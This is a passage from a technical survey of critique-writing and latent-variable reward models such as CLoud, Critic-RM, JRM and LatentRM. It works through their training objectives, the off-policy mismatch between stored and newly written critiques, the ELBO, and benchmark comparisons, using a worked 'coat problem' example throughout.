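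Suppose the model critiques each answer to the coat problem four times. Answer 1, the correct one, gets 9, 8, 3 and 8, and Answer 2 gets 4, 5, 6 and 5. The averages are 7 and 5, so the pair is kept. The critique that gave Answer 1 a 3 is also kept, unless the later grading removes it.

The model learns to write critiques by training on a loss that makes the selected critiques more probable. The early passes through the data use only this loss. During the last pass, the weight shifts gradually to the ranking loss on the scalar rewards, because reward models tend to overfit when they see the same comparisons repeatedly.

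Yu and colleagues already call the critiques latent variables. They write the probability of the human preference as a sum over all possible critiques, weighted by how likely an ideal critic would be to write each one:

$$P(1\succ 2\mid x)=\sum_{z_1,z_2}P(1\succ 2\mid x,z_1,z_2)\;p^*(z_1\mid x_1)\;p^*(z_2\mid x_2)$$

The ideal critic *p*\* is unknown, so the method uses the filtered critiques in its place. Human preferences therefore influence how critiques are written through the verbal scores used in the filter, not through the scalar reward. The method cannot detect when a discarded critique would have helped the scorer rank the answers better.

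Critic-RM was 3.7 to 7.3 per cent more accurate than standard reward models and LLM judges. Its critiques also helped language models correct faulty reasoning, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless describes the critiques of both CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of producing rewards, because neither method trains the model to write critiques that guide revisions. A critique can help with revision without having influenced the score.

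### The off-policy problem

Text is on-policy if the current version of a model wrote it, and off-policy if an older version or another model did. CLoud and Critic-RM both train the scorer on stored critiques, which causes a mismatch in three stages:

1. The scorer learns from a fixed set of critiques, and adjusts to what their wording implies about an answer.
2. The generator keeps changing, because its own loss and the ranking loss both update the network.
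3. In use, the scorer reads critiques from the final generator, which may differ from everything it was trained on.

If *p*₀ is the distribution of the stored critiques and *p*_T is that of the finished generator, training minimises the first of these quantities, but performance depends on the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0(z\mid x)}\bigl[-\log P(y\mid x,z)\bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_T(z\mid x)}\bigl[-\log P(y\mid x,z)\bigr]$$

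For example, suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the stored critiques report an error in 95 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. An answer with no reported error then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the scorer learns to give such answers high scores. If the finished generator reports an error in only 60 per cent of wrong answers, that chance rises to about 30 per cent, but the scorer still gives them high scores.

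Ankner and colleagues measured the effect by skipping the second step of CLoud's training, so that the scorer was trained on the 405B model's critiques but used with the smaller model's own. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B, which left the 8B model less accurate than an ordinary scalar model without critiques. When the models chose the best of 16 answers, the win rate fell by 3.31 points for the 8B and 1.56 for the 70B, more than critiques had added for either model.

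This is also evidence that the scalar reward depends on the critique, since a scorer that ignored the critique should hardly perform worse when another model writes it. But it doesn't show that the scorer responds to the stated reasons, because the two sets of critiques probably differed in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in how many errors they identified.

On-policy training might make the score depend less on the critique. A scorer that trains on the smaller model's unreliable critiques can learn how often they are wrong and rely more on *x*. That would raise accuracy but make the critiques less useful to an auditor.

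CLoud has the model rewrite its critiques once, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, because training continues afterwards. Lee and colleagues point out that stored critiques become increasingly off-policy as training proceeds, so LatentRM samples new ones at every step. The drift within CLoud's last step is probably much smaller than the difference between an 8B and a 405B writer, so the 5.60 points are a poor guide to how much that drift hurts performance. Critic-RM has a further mismatch, because its scorer trains only on pairs whose critiques favour the right answer on average. The scorer is trained on few misleading critiques, and could learn to rely on them too much. Ye and colleagues' design has no drift, since the writer never changes, but it requires running a second model for every score.

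### Training on critiques without reading them

*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only during training. Its model, JRM, scores edited images. A shared network turns the images and the editing instruction into an internal representation. One head computes the reward from this representation, and another learns to reproduce critiques that GPT-5 wrote for 200,000 training examples. The loss gives 70 per cent of the weight to the critiques and 30 per cent to ranking. As in CLoud, the critique loss doesn't contain the reward.

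In use, JRM computes the reward without generating a critique. The score is a function of *x* alone, so a trace has no effect on it. A developer can switch on the critique head to diagnose a strange score. The critique may be accurate, since both heads use the same representation, but editing it would not change the reward.

Training on critiques still improved the rewards. The researchers kept the images and preference labels fixed, varied the text, and measured percentage accuracy on two benchmarks.

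| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, ranking only | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques of other examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques by a writer that had not seen the example's score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques by a writer that had seen the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Attaching critiques to the wrong examples seriously hurt performance, so the benefit came from each critique's assessment of its example rather than from language training in general.

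These results make CLoud's gains harder to interpret. CLoud also trains a critique head and a reward head on one network, so some of its advantage over scalar models may come from a better representation of *x*, without the scorer using the critique. JRM works with images, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for text. Scoring the same answers with CLoud's critiques blanked out or swapped would show how much of the gain depends on reading them.

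### Reasoning only when the model is uncertain

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, which writes a reasoning trace for only some inputs. It first produces several answers without step-by-step reasoning. If at least 80 per cent of them agree, it returns the common answer, as happened for about 58 per cent of the benchmark examples. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a separate scorer rates the quality of each from 0 to 1. E-GRM then returns the verdict from the highest-scoring chain.

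The model first learns to write its reasoning by imitating a teacher model's chains. The scorer learns from reference quality scores supplied by people or by a teacher model. Its loss combines a Huber loss and a hinge loss. The Huber loss penalises distance from the reference score without letting a few extreme errors dominate. The hinge loss penalises the scorer when it fails to score a better chain above a worse one by a set margin.

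Reinforcement learning then trains the generator with a reward that includes the scorer's output:

$$R = S(x,r^{+})-S(x,r^{-})+\beta\cdot[\text{the answer in } r^{+}\text{ is correct}]$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are a preferred and a dispreferred chain, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The objective that trains the writing includes a scalar score, unlike in CLoud, Critic-RM and JRM. As printed, the objective averages this reward over stored pairs, so it is unclear how a newly written chain would be rewarded. Unlike a hybrid's scorer, this one grades the reasoning, and the verdict on the answers is still text.

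An auditor has no trace to read for the inputs that skip reasoning, and those inputs aren't always easy. Shaik and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict every time they repeated a comparison, but often reversed it when the answers were swapped. A model that consistently prefers headings would choose Answer 2 on the coat problem every time, so it would skip reasoning and never write out the division that could correct it. For the remaining inputs, the auditor can read the verdict in the chosen chain, but doesn't learn why the scorer preferred that chain or whether the chain's reasons produced its verdict.

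### Can a scorer neglect part of its input?

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of the input affect the scores that reward models give in mathematics. These models read a question and a worked solution and estimate whether the solution is correct. In one experiment, a language model wrote eight solutions to each question and the reward model picked one. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with a different one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four sets of problems.

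| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, judges the whole solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, judges each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept between three fifths and nine tenths of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a scorer can often reconstruct the question from it.

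Supplying the wrong question reduced the gain far more, eliminating it for three of the four models, so the models do use the question when they have it. In a related test on the smaller Skywork model, changing the numbers in the question tended to disturb the rewards more than deleting the question did. Deleting an input can make it look unimportant when the scorer can recover the same information elsewhere.

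The experiment shows that a scorer trained to predict correct labels can do well while making little use of an input it should need. None of these models read a critique, so the result doesn't establish that hybrids make little use of theirs, but the same could happen in a hybrid because its scorer also reads *x*. A hybrid could also rely too much on the critique. These reward models relied heavily on the worked solution, and a critique is a similar kind of text. If the scorer relied on a coherent critique without checking it against the answer, a false claim about Answer 1 would lower that answer's reward. The score would then depend causally on the trace, and an auditor could learn what changed it, but the reward would be wrong.

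Blanking out a hybrid's critique is therefore too weak a test on its own, and an experimenter should also replace it with critiques that have different content.

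## How a trace is trained as a latent variable

LatentRM learns to write evaluations from preference data alone. The data contain the input *x* and the human ranking *y* but no correct trace, so Lee and colleagues treat the trace as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a probabilistic model. They train the generator based on how well the scorer ranks the answers when given the trace.

### The likelihood and its lower bound

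The model combines two probabilities. The generator, with parameters θ, writes a trace *z* with probability *p*(*z* | *x*). The scorer, with parameters φ, gives the human ranking a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), which follows from its scalar rewards by the Plackett–Luce formula. Averaging over every trace the generator might write gives the probability that the whole model assigns to the ranking:

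$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)$$

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts θ and φ to make the logarithm of this probability as large as possible across the dataset.

Suppose the generator writes only two traces for the coat problem, each half the time. Trace A describes the error in Answer 2, which takes 20 per cent of the wrong price. Given this trace, the scorer puts Answer 1's reward 2.20 above Answer 2's, so the human ranking has a probability of 0.9. Trace B contains praise for Answer 2's headings and full working. Given trace B, the scorer puts Answer 1's reward 0.85 below Answer 2's, so the human ranking has a probability of 0.3. The two probabilities average 0.6, so the log-likelihood is ln 0.6 = −0.511.

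A real generator can write far more traces than any computer could add up, and the exact gradient has the same problem. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive it as an average over the posterior, the distribution of traces given both the input and the label:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

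In the example, trace A has a posterior probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75, and trace B has 0.25. The denominator, 0.6, is the sum over all traces, which nobody can compute for a real model.

Variational inference replaces the likelihood with something computable. It starts from any distribution *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) that is easy to sample from and rewrites the sum as an average under *q*. Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

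$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)}{q(z\mid x,y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term is high when the scorer ranks the answers correctly after reading traces from *q*. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It penalises *q* for producing traces the generator would rarely write. The bound equals the true log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from *q* to the posterior, so it is exact when *q* is the posterior. In the example, setting *q* to the posterior gives −0.380 − 0.131 = −0.511.

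LatentRM uses the generator itself as *q*. The KL term vanishes, leaving

$$\max_{\theta,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\bigr]$$

| Trace | Share of the generator's output | Probability of the human ranking | Its logarithm | Difference from the average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finds the wrong base | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.105 | +0.549 |
| B, praises the headings | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.549 |

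The average of the two logarithms is −0.655, which is 0.144 below the true log-likelihood. The last column holds the advantages, which determine how training changes the generator.

Raising the bound doesn't always raise the likelihood. Suppose another version of the model gives the human ranking a probability of 0.55 after either trace. The likelihood falls from 0.6 to 0.55, but the bound rises from −0.655 to −0.598. The bound favours a model whose ranking varies little from one trace to the next.

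Averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. In the coat example, this bound is −0.583 with two traces drawn from the generator. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of bound to train models on mathematics and code. LatentRM samples eight traces per input but averages the logarithms of their probabilities, so the extra traces make its estimate of the looser bound more precise but don't tighten the bound.

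### What the training maximises

Training LatentRM maximises the likelihood of the human ranking, and that likelihood is computed from the scalar rewards. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues write that LatentRM learns traces to "explicitly maximize the likelihood of downstream scalar rewards". This is not literally accurate, because the scorer outputs fixed numbers for any given *x* and *z*, not a probability for each reward value, and the data contain no correct rewards for training to steer it towards.

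The training objective depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a trace that raises both by 10 doesn't improve it. A trace improves the objective by widening the gap in favour of the answer the annotator chose, and the improvement shrinks as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 1 to 2 raises the log-probability of the annotator's choice by 0.186, while widening it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

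The paper's introduction also contains log *p*(*y* | *z*), which would describe a scorer that reads only the trace, but the derivation and the architecture both use *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the scorer also reads *x*. The difference matters to an auditor because if the scorer read only *z*, everything that influenced the score would have to pass through the written trace.

### What the generator writes and what the scorer reads

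LatentRM is listwise, meaning one prompt contains all the candidate answers. The generator follows the template described earlier, writing criteria first, then evaluations, then verbal scores. The order of the criteria depends on the type of task. For logical reasoning, the template suggests putting the correct final answer first, then the logic of the steps, then presentation. If an answer raises a safety or legal risk, safety must come first. In the evaluations, the template encourages the generator to compare answers and quote from them. No two verbal scores can be the same, so the template suggests scores such as 7.9 and 8.1 for answers that are nearly equal.

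The scorer starts as a copy of the generator with a randomly initialised scalar head added. The two networks then have separate parameters, unlike CLoud's two heads, which share a network. For each answer, the scalar head takes as input the hidden state at the last token before the digits of that answer's verbal score. The head uses the same weights for every answer, so the rewards differ only because the hidden states differ.

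Reading the hidden state just before each score keeps the verbal scores out of the scalar reward only for the first answer. Language models of this kind have causal attention, in which each position can use everything earlier in the text and nothing later. Suppose the trace ends by giving Answer 1 a 9.0 and Answer 2 a 2.0. The hidden state for Answer 1 comes before both numbers, but the one for Answer 2 comes after the 9.0, so *s*₂ can depend on it. With two answers, any change in *s*₂ changes the predicted preference. Some mathematics prompts in the training data have eight answers, so the last reward can depend on seven verbal scores.

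If an experimenter changes only the 9.0 to 3.0, *s*₁ cannot change, and any change in *s*₂ measures how much *s*₂ depends on the first verbal score.

Even *s*₁ isn't fully separate from the score that follows it. The original language model uses the hidden state at that position to predict the first digit of the verbal score. The scorer starts as a copy of that model, so even before training its hidden state contains information about the number the generator is likely to write.

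### A training step

Lee and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, for both parts and make one pass through about 43,000 inputs. Each step has five parts:

1. The generator writes eight traces for each of 128 inputs, with up to 8,192 tokens per trace.
2. The scorer reads each trace with its input and outputs the scalar rewards. The log-probability of the human ranking under those rewards becomes the trace's training reward, *R*.
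3. For each input, the algorithm averages *R* over the eight traces and subtracts this average from each *R* to get the trace's advantage, *A*.
4. The scorer's parameters change to make the human ranking more probable given each trace. This is ordinary supervised learning, as in a scalar reward model.
5. The generator's parameters change to make traces with positive advantages more probable and traces with negative advantages less probable.

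The two updates follow these gradients, in which an average over sampled traces replaces each expectation:

$$\nabla_\varphi=\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\nabla_\varphi\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\bigr],\qquad \nabla_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\bigr]$$

LatentRM updates the generator with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, because a trace consists of discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass back through sampling. The paper describes the training as end-to-end, but the generator receives only one number for an entire trace. If trace A contains a correct calculation and an irrelevant remark about tone, the same update makes both more probable. Training needs many traces to separate the sentences that help from those that merely appear alongside them.

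In the coat example, the generator's update makes trace A more common and trace B rarer. The scorer's update raises Answer 1's reward relative to the other answer's after both traces, in proportion to 1 minus the probability the scorer gives the human ranking, which is 0.1 after trace A and 0.7 after trace B. The scorer therefore gets its largest corrections from traces that led to the wrong ranking, and learns to rank the answers correctly even after reading them.

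The exact likelihood would give the generator similar weights here, +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +0.549 and −0.549. The difference is much larger when a trace badly misleads the scorer. If the probability after trace B were 0.001, the exact weights would be about +1 and −1, but LatentRM's advantages would be +3.40 and −3.40. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a single very misleading trace can dominate the update for its input.

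Some traces lack the required format, so the scorer may not find the positions where it should read the rewards. LatentRM computes the average and the advantages from the valid traces only, and gives each malformed trace the lowest valid advantage minus 1. If a third trace in the coat example left out its scores, its advantage would be −1.549. If every trace for an input is malformed, each gets an advantage of −1. This rule isn't part of the likelihood, so the generator's training signal also contains a separate reward for following the template.

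The scalar head starts with random weights, so the first training rewards come from a scorer that hasn't learned to rank anything. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that training the scorer and the generator together from the first step is stable. One possible reason is that LatentRM only subtracts the average reward, while GRPO usually also divides by the spread. If an untrained scorer gives nearly the same reward after every trace, the advantages are close to zero and the generator hardly changes until the scorer has learned something. The scorer's learning rate is also five times the generator's.

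Because the generator writes new traces at every step, LatentRM avoids most of the off-policy mismatch that affected CLoud.

The closest comparison model, MultitaskRM, has the same architecture and on-policy sampling, but it rewards the generator with Kendall's tau between the verbal scores and the human ranking. Suppose a trace explains the wrong base correctly but then gives Answer 2 the higher verbal score. MultitaskRM gives that trace the worst possible reward, −1, regardless of how it affects the scorer. LatentRM can give it a high reward if the explanation helps the scorer. Kendall's tau also has only two values for a pair without ties, while the log-probability distinguishes a trace that helps a little from one that helps a lot.

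### Earlier methods that treat reasoning as latent

Researchers had already used this approach to train models that answer questions. The main early example is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a rationale for each question, and developers fine-tune it on the rationales that lead to the correct answer. If its answer is wrong, the model may try again with the correct answer as a hint.

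Phan and colleagues describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient method whose objective is the probability of a correct answer rather than its logarithm. The gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. A question the model solves 5 per cent of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.05, and one it solves 80 per cent of the time gets 0.80, so training can give too little weight to the questions the model has most to learn from. Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, where the weights for the same two questions would be 0.23 and 2. Generative reward models trained only on their verdicts also use right-or-wrong rewards. LatentRM's objective avoids this weighting because it averages logarithms and does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

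Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, approximates the exact gradient by sampling from the posterior. It stores one rationale per question. At each step the model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the correct answer. Training then makes the stored rationales more probable. A refinement reduces random variation in the updates by also making incorrect rationales less probable.

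With preference labels, no trace is simply correct or incorrect, but the general rule behind TRICE still works. It accepts a new trace with probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*_new)/*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*_old), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. In the coat example, the method would always accept trace A as a replacement for trace B, but would accept B as a replacement for A only a third of the time. Over many steps it would hold trace A 75 per cent of the time, which is the posterior probability computed earlier.

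Across 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8 per cent accuracy and STaR 62.0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TRICE scored 74.7 and STaR 53.5. A simpler method, which samples four new rationales each time and trains on the correct ones, scored lower than TRICE on the 27 tasks (64.6) but higher on GSM8K (77.9), so approximating the posterior more closely evidently doesn't always give a better model.

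LaTRO (2024) and a method by Tang and colleagues (2025) are closer to LatentRM. Both sample traces from the question alone and reward each trace according to how probable it makes a reference answer. Neither needs a program to check answers, so Tang and colleagues could train on material such as mathematical proofs. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as setting *q* equal to the generator, as LatentRM also does. LatentRM uses the probability of a human ranking instead of the probability of an answer's text, and computes it with a separate scorer.

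### Letting the trace writer see the label

Sampling from the generator can miss useful traces. If only 1 in 100 of its traces identifies the error in an answer, a set of eight contains such a trace less than 8 per cent of the time. In the other sets, training can only compare poor traces with each other. A model given the label could write useful traces more often, and its distribution would approximate the posterior more closely.

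*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* describes one way to train a model to produce texts in proportion to their posterior probability, instead of concentrating on the single best text. It uses generative flow networks, a form of reinforcement learning designed for this kind of sampling.

Zhou and colleagues train a second model that reads the question together with the correct answer as a hint. This model writes eight traces per question, and each trace gets a weight before the main model learns from it. The weight is the product of two factors:

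$$\rho=\frac{p_\theta(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}\times p_\theta(\text{correct answer}\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is small when the hinted model is likely to write a trace but the main model is not. It should therefore suppress arguments that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. The second factor measures how often the main model answers correctly after reading the trace.

Removing the hint lowered the main model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 55.7 to 48.2 per cent, and its average on the other benchmarks from 46.1 to 37.8. These drops are large, so traces written with access to the answer are clearly better for training.

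The safeguard in the first factor is weaker in practice than in theory. Multiplying thousands of token probabilities gives very erratic weights, so Zhou and colleagues use the average ratio per token instead. If every token of a 1,000-token trace is 1 per cent less probable under the main model, the true ratio is about 0.00004 but the averaged ratio is 0.99, so a trace that the main model would almost never write can keep nearly all its weight.

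Wen and colleagues use one model for both roles. During training, their method, CoVRL, randomly chooses between two prompts. One asks for reasoning and then an answer, and the other supplies the correct answer and asks for the reasoning behind it. They argue against training only on traces written with the answer given, because a model in use never sees the answer and could be poorly trained on the traces it writes without it.

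They tested several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same data. Averages over nine benchmarks were as follows, in per cent.

| Method | Trace writer sees the answer in training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 37.8 |
| LaTRO | never | 44.7 |
| Tang and colleagues' method | never | 46.5 |
| RLPR | never | 47.9 |
| RAVR | yes | 47.8 |
| CoVRL | half the time | 50.2 |

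Two other recent methods, RAVR and RLPR, scored nearly the same, which suggests that showing the model the answer before it writes a trace is no advantage by itself. CoVRL, which mixes traces written with and without the answer, scored higher than both. It performed best with an even split, and better with 90 per cent of the traces from the answer-aware prompt than with 10 per cent.

Lee and colleagues avoid a label-aware writer in LatentRM because it would require training another language model and might produce spurious justifications for whatever label it received. Phan and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried a method with a trained, answer-aware writer. The writer copied the ordinary model's reasoning almost to the end and then inserted the correct answer, even when the reasoning led to a different one. The KL divergence between the two models was about 0.61 nats over the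 reasoning and about 42.5 nats over the final answer. Zhou and colleagues also report that a hinted model may leak the answer into its trace. To discourage this, they train the hinted model on traces that the main model wrote without a hint, giving more weight to those that led to correct answers.

This also makes one of CoVRL's results hard to interpret. Throughout training, traces from the answer-aware prompt earned higher rewards than traces from the ordinary prompt, which Wen and colleagues take as evidence that the answer provides useful guidance. But a trace that simply reveals the answer would also earn a high reward.

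The danger is probably greater for preference labels than for mathematics, because it is easy to argue for either of two answers. One can nearly always be called clearer and the other more thorough. If a careless annotator had preferred Answer 2 in the coat example, a label-aware writer could have justified that choice by praising the answer's headings.

The problem remains when the label is hidden from the generator, because the label still determines the training reward. With the careless annotator's label, the ranking has probability 0.1 after trace A and 0.7 after trace B. The advantages are −0.973 and +0.973, so LatentRM makes the praise of headings more common. Hiding the label still helps because the generator has to write the same distribution of traces whether or not this annotator was careless, so isolated mistakes tend to cancel out. But if many annotators shared a preference for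 headings, the generator would learn to write traces that support it.

### Other latent-variable reward models

Critic-RM had already expressed the probability of a preference as a sum over possible critiques, but it trained critique generation by filtering critiques on their verbal scores. Lee and colleagues describe LatentRM as, to their knowledge, the first work to treat reasoning as a latent variable in a model with a generator and a scalar scorer. LatentRM seems to differ from Critic-RM in training the generator directly with the likelihood computed from the scalar rewards.

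*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the ELBO to judging images. A 32-billion-parameter teacher model sees two images, the user's request and a label showing which image people preferred, and writes a rationale. The teacher then reads the rationale without the label and predicts the preferred image. The method discards rationales that lead to a wrong prediction, which leaves about 72 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the remaining rationales without seeing the label. This filtering raises the first term of the ELBO, and the student's training reduces the KL term.

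The student chose the preferred image in 64.2 per cent of comparisons on a text-to-image benchmark and 80.1 per cent on an image-editing benchmark. A student that learned from the same teacher without the preference labels scored 57.4 and 62.8 per cent. The labels therefore improved the training material.

The check only partly guards against false justifications. The template has the teacher score both images and name a winner on each aspect, so a rationale with the right winner can pass even if its stated reasons are false. The teacher is also given the images again during the check and might infer the label from them instead of from the rationale. The check should remove most rationales that contradict the label, but a confident description of a nonexistent flaw could easily pass. The finished model writes its scores as text, so it has no scalar head whose rewards could differ from the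 written scores.

Other reward models use the same mathematics with latent variables that are not written reasoning. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses data on how users reacted to answers, and its latent variables are what each user preferred and how inclined the user was to react. The ELBO helps distinguish users who disliked an answer from users who didn't react to it.

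*VRM* (2026) infers one latent variable from the prompt and another from the prompt and answer together. Its lower bound contains the probability of the preference signal given those two variables alone, so the prompt and answer can affect the prediction only through them. LatentRM's scorer can also use the prompt and answer directly.

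## What the LatentRM experiments show

Lee and colleagues trained four reward models from the same language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 43,000 inputs. General conversation and mathematics make up 70 per cent of the data. They trained each model with a single random seed because online reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

ScalarRM is an ordinary scalar model, and GenerativeRM gives a verbal score after an evaluation. MultitaskRM and LatentRM are hybrids that differ in how they train the generator: MultitaskRM rewards it for correct verbal scores, while LatentRM rewards it for traces that help the scorer.

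| Reward model | Answers read | Writes a trace | Test log-likelihood | RM-Bench, % | PPE Correctness, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalarRM | one at a time | no | −1.175 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| GenerativeRM | all together | yes | – | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| MultitaskRM | all together | yes | −1.053 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | all together | yes | −1.031 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the human ranking, and values closer to zero are better. It is measured on held-out data from the same sources as the training data. LatentRM's log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 35.7 per cent for a typical ranking, compared with 34.9 for MultitaskRM and 30.9 for ScalarRM. The two benchmarks measure accuracy on other kinds of data.

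These results bear on whether reading a trace helps the scorer, and whether training the trace through the scorer works better than giving the generator and the scorer separate objectives. MultitaskRM, which uses separate objectives, achieves about 85 per cent of LatentRM's improvement over ScalarRM in log-likelihood and on RM-Bench, and 97 per cent on PPE Correctness. Only the small remainder of the improvement therefore supports LatentRM's own training method.

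### Does a trace help the scorer?

LatentRM's largest gains over ScalarRM are in mathematics. It picks the better answer in 90.9 per cent of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with ScalarRM's 71.1, and in 92.7 per cent of the MATH pairs in PPE, compared with 76.1. Style also misleads LatentRM less. ScalarRM's accuracy falls from 86.7 per cent on RM-Bench's easy pairs to 61.6 on its hard ones, where style is most misleading, while LatentRM's falls only from 83.5 to 81.3.

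LatentRM is worse than ScalarRM at judging whether answers follow instructions, scoring 55.4 per cent on that part of PPE against ScalarRM's 64.1. The original language model scored 53.2 per cent when Lee and colleagues prompted it to write evaluations, so LatentRM's training probably didn't cause the weakness. Instructions often include formal rules such as a word limit, and a model can write that an answer meets the limit without counting the words.

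ScalarRM has no trace and scores each answer without reading the others. The experiments lack a control in which a scalar model reads all the answers together and scores them without writing anything.

Reading the answers together could matter a great deal on PPE. The benchmark has five pairs of answers per prompt, which Lee and colleagues merged into a single list for the models that read answers together. Given up to ten answers to a mathematics problem, such a model, unlike ScalarRM, can favour the most common result, which is usually a good guess.

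*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint scoring in models that score answers about images and videos without writing a trace. With one 4-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy was 54.0 per cent when the model scored answers separately and 64.8 when it scored them together. With a base model from the Qwen family, the averages were 63.0 and 65.1. The Qwen model did better with separate scoring on the three image benchmarks made up of pairs, but better with joint scoring when choosing the best of four answers. The joint models also used a different loss, but this explains little of the first model's gain, since that model still averaged 63.8 when it scored answers together under the Plackett–Luce loss.

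If text models behave similarly, joint reading could explain a good part of LatentRM's lead over ScalarRM, especially on PPE's longer lists, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to providing the missing control in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. They trained a single model to judge a pair of answers in two modes. In the fast mode, its first token is its verdict. In the slow mode, the word "tie" at the end of the same prompt makes it reason before deciding. The model sees both answers and uses the same parameters in both modes.

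| Model and mode | RewardBench, % | RM-Bench, % | JudgeBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fast | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, slow | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench by 6.9 points, about the same as the 7.1-point gap between ScalarRM and LatentRM. The comparison between the model's slow (reasoning) and fast modes slightly favours the slow mode, which received a further stage of reinforcement learning that did almost nothing for the fast mode. The slow mode also gives its verdict as text, so the result doesn't show how much a scalar scorer gains from a reasoning trace. It is still good evidence that a trace helps on RM-Bench even when the model already has both answers as input.

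A reward model can reach this accuracy without writing a trace. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary scalar models on 26 million carefully selected pairs. Their version of Qwen3-4B reads one answer at a time and writes nothing, yet it scores 81.6 per cent on RM-Bench and 74.7 per cent on PPE Correctness, where it beats LatentRM by 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues omit it from their comparison with outside models and list an older Skywork model, which scores 64.7 and 62.5 per cent on the same benchmarks. LatentRM used about one six-hundredth as many training examples, though many of its examples contain more than two answers. Its traces may therefore mainly make up for a shortage of preference data, much as Ye and colleagues found with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo.

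### What the scalar head contributes

GenerativeRM and MultitaskRM reward their generators in the same way, so their traces are probably similar in quality, but MultitaskRM scores 7.9 points higher on PPE Correctness. On the programming pairs, GenerativeRM scores 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing, while MultitaskRM scores 61.3 per cent. On RM-Bench, the difference is only 0.4 points. Replacing the verbal scores with a trained scalar head seems to matter most when the model ranks a long list.

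This explanation is supported by Lee and colleagues' experiment with matched text, in which a scalar model ranked answers better than a generative model. The experiment isolates the effect of the scalar head but not that of the trace, because both models read the evaluation. The scalar head's extra information may have come from the evaluation or directly from the answers.

### Does training through the scorer help?

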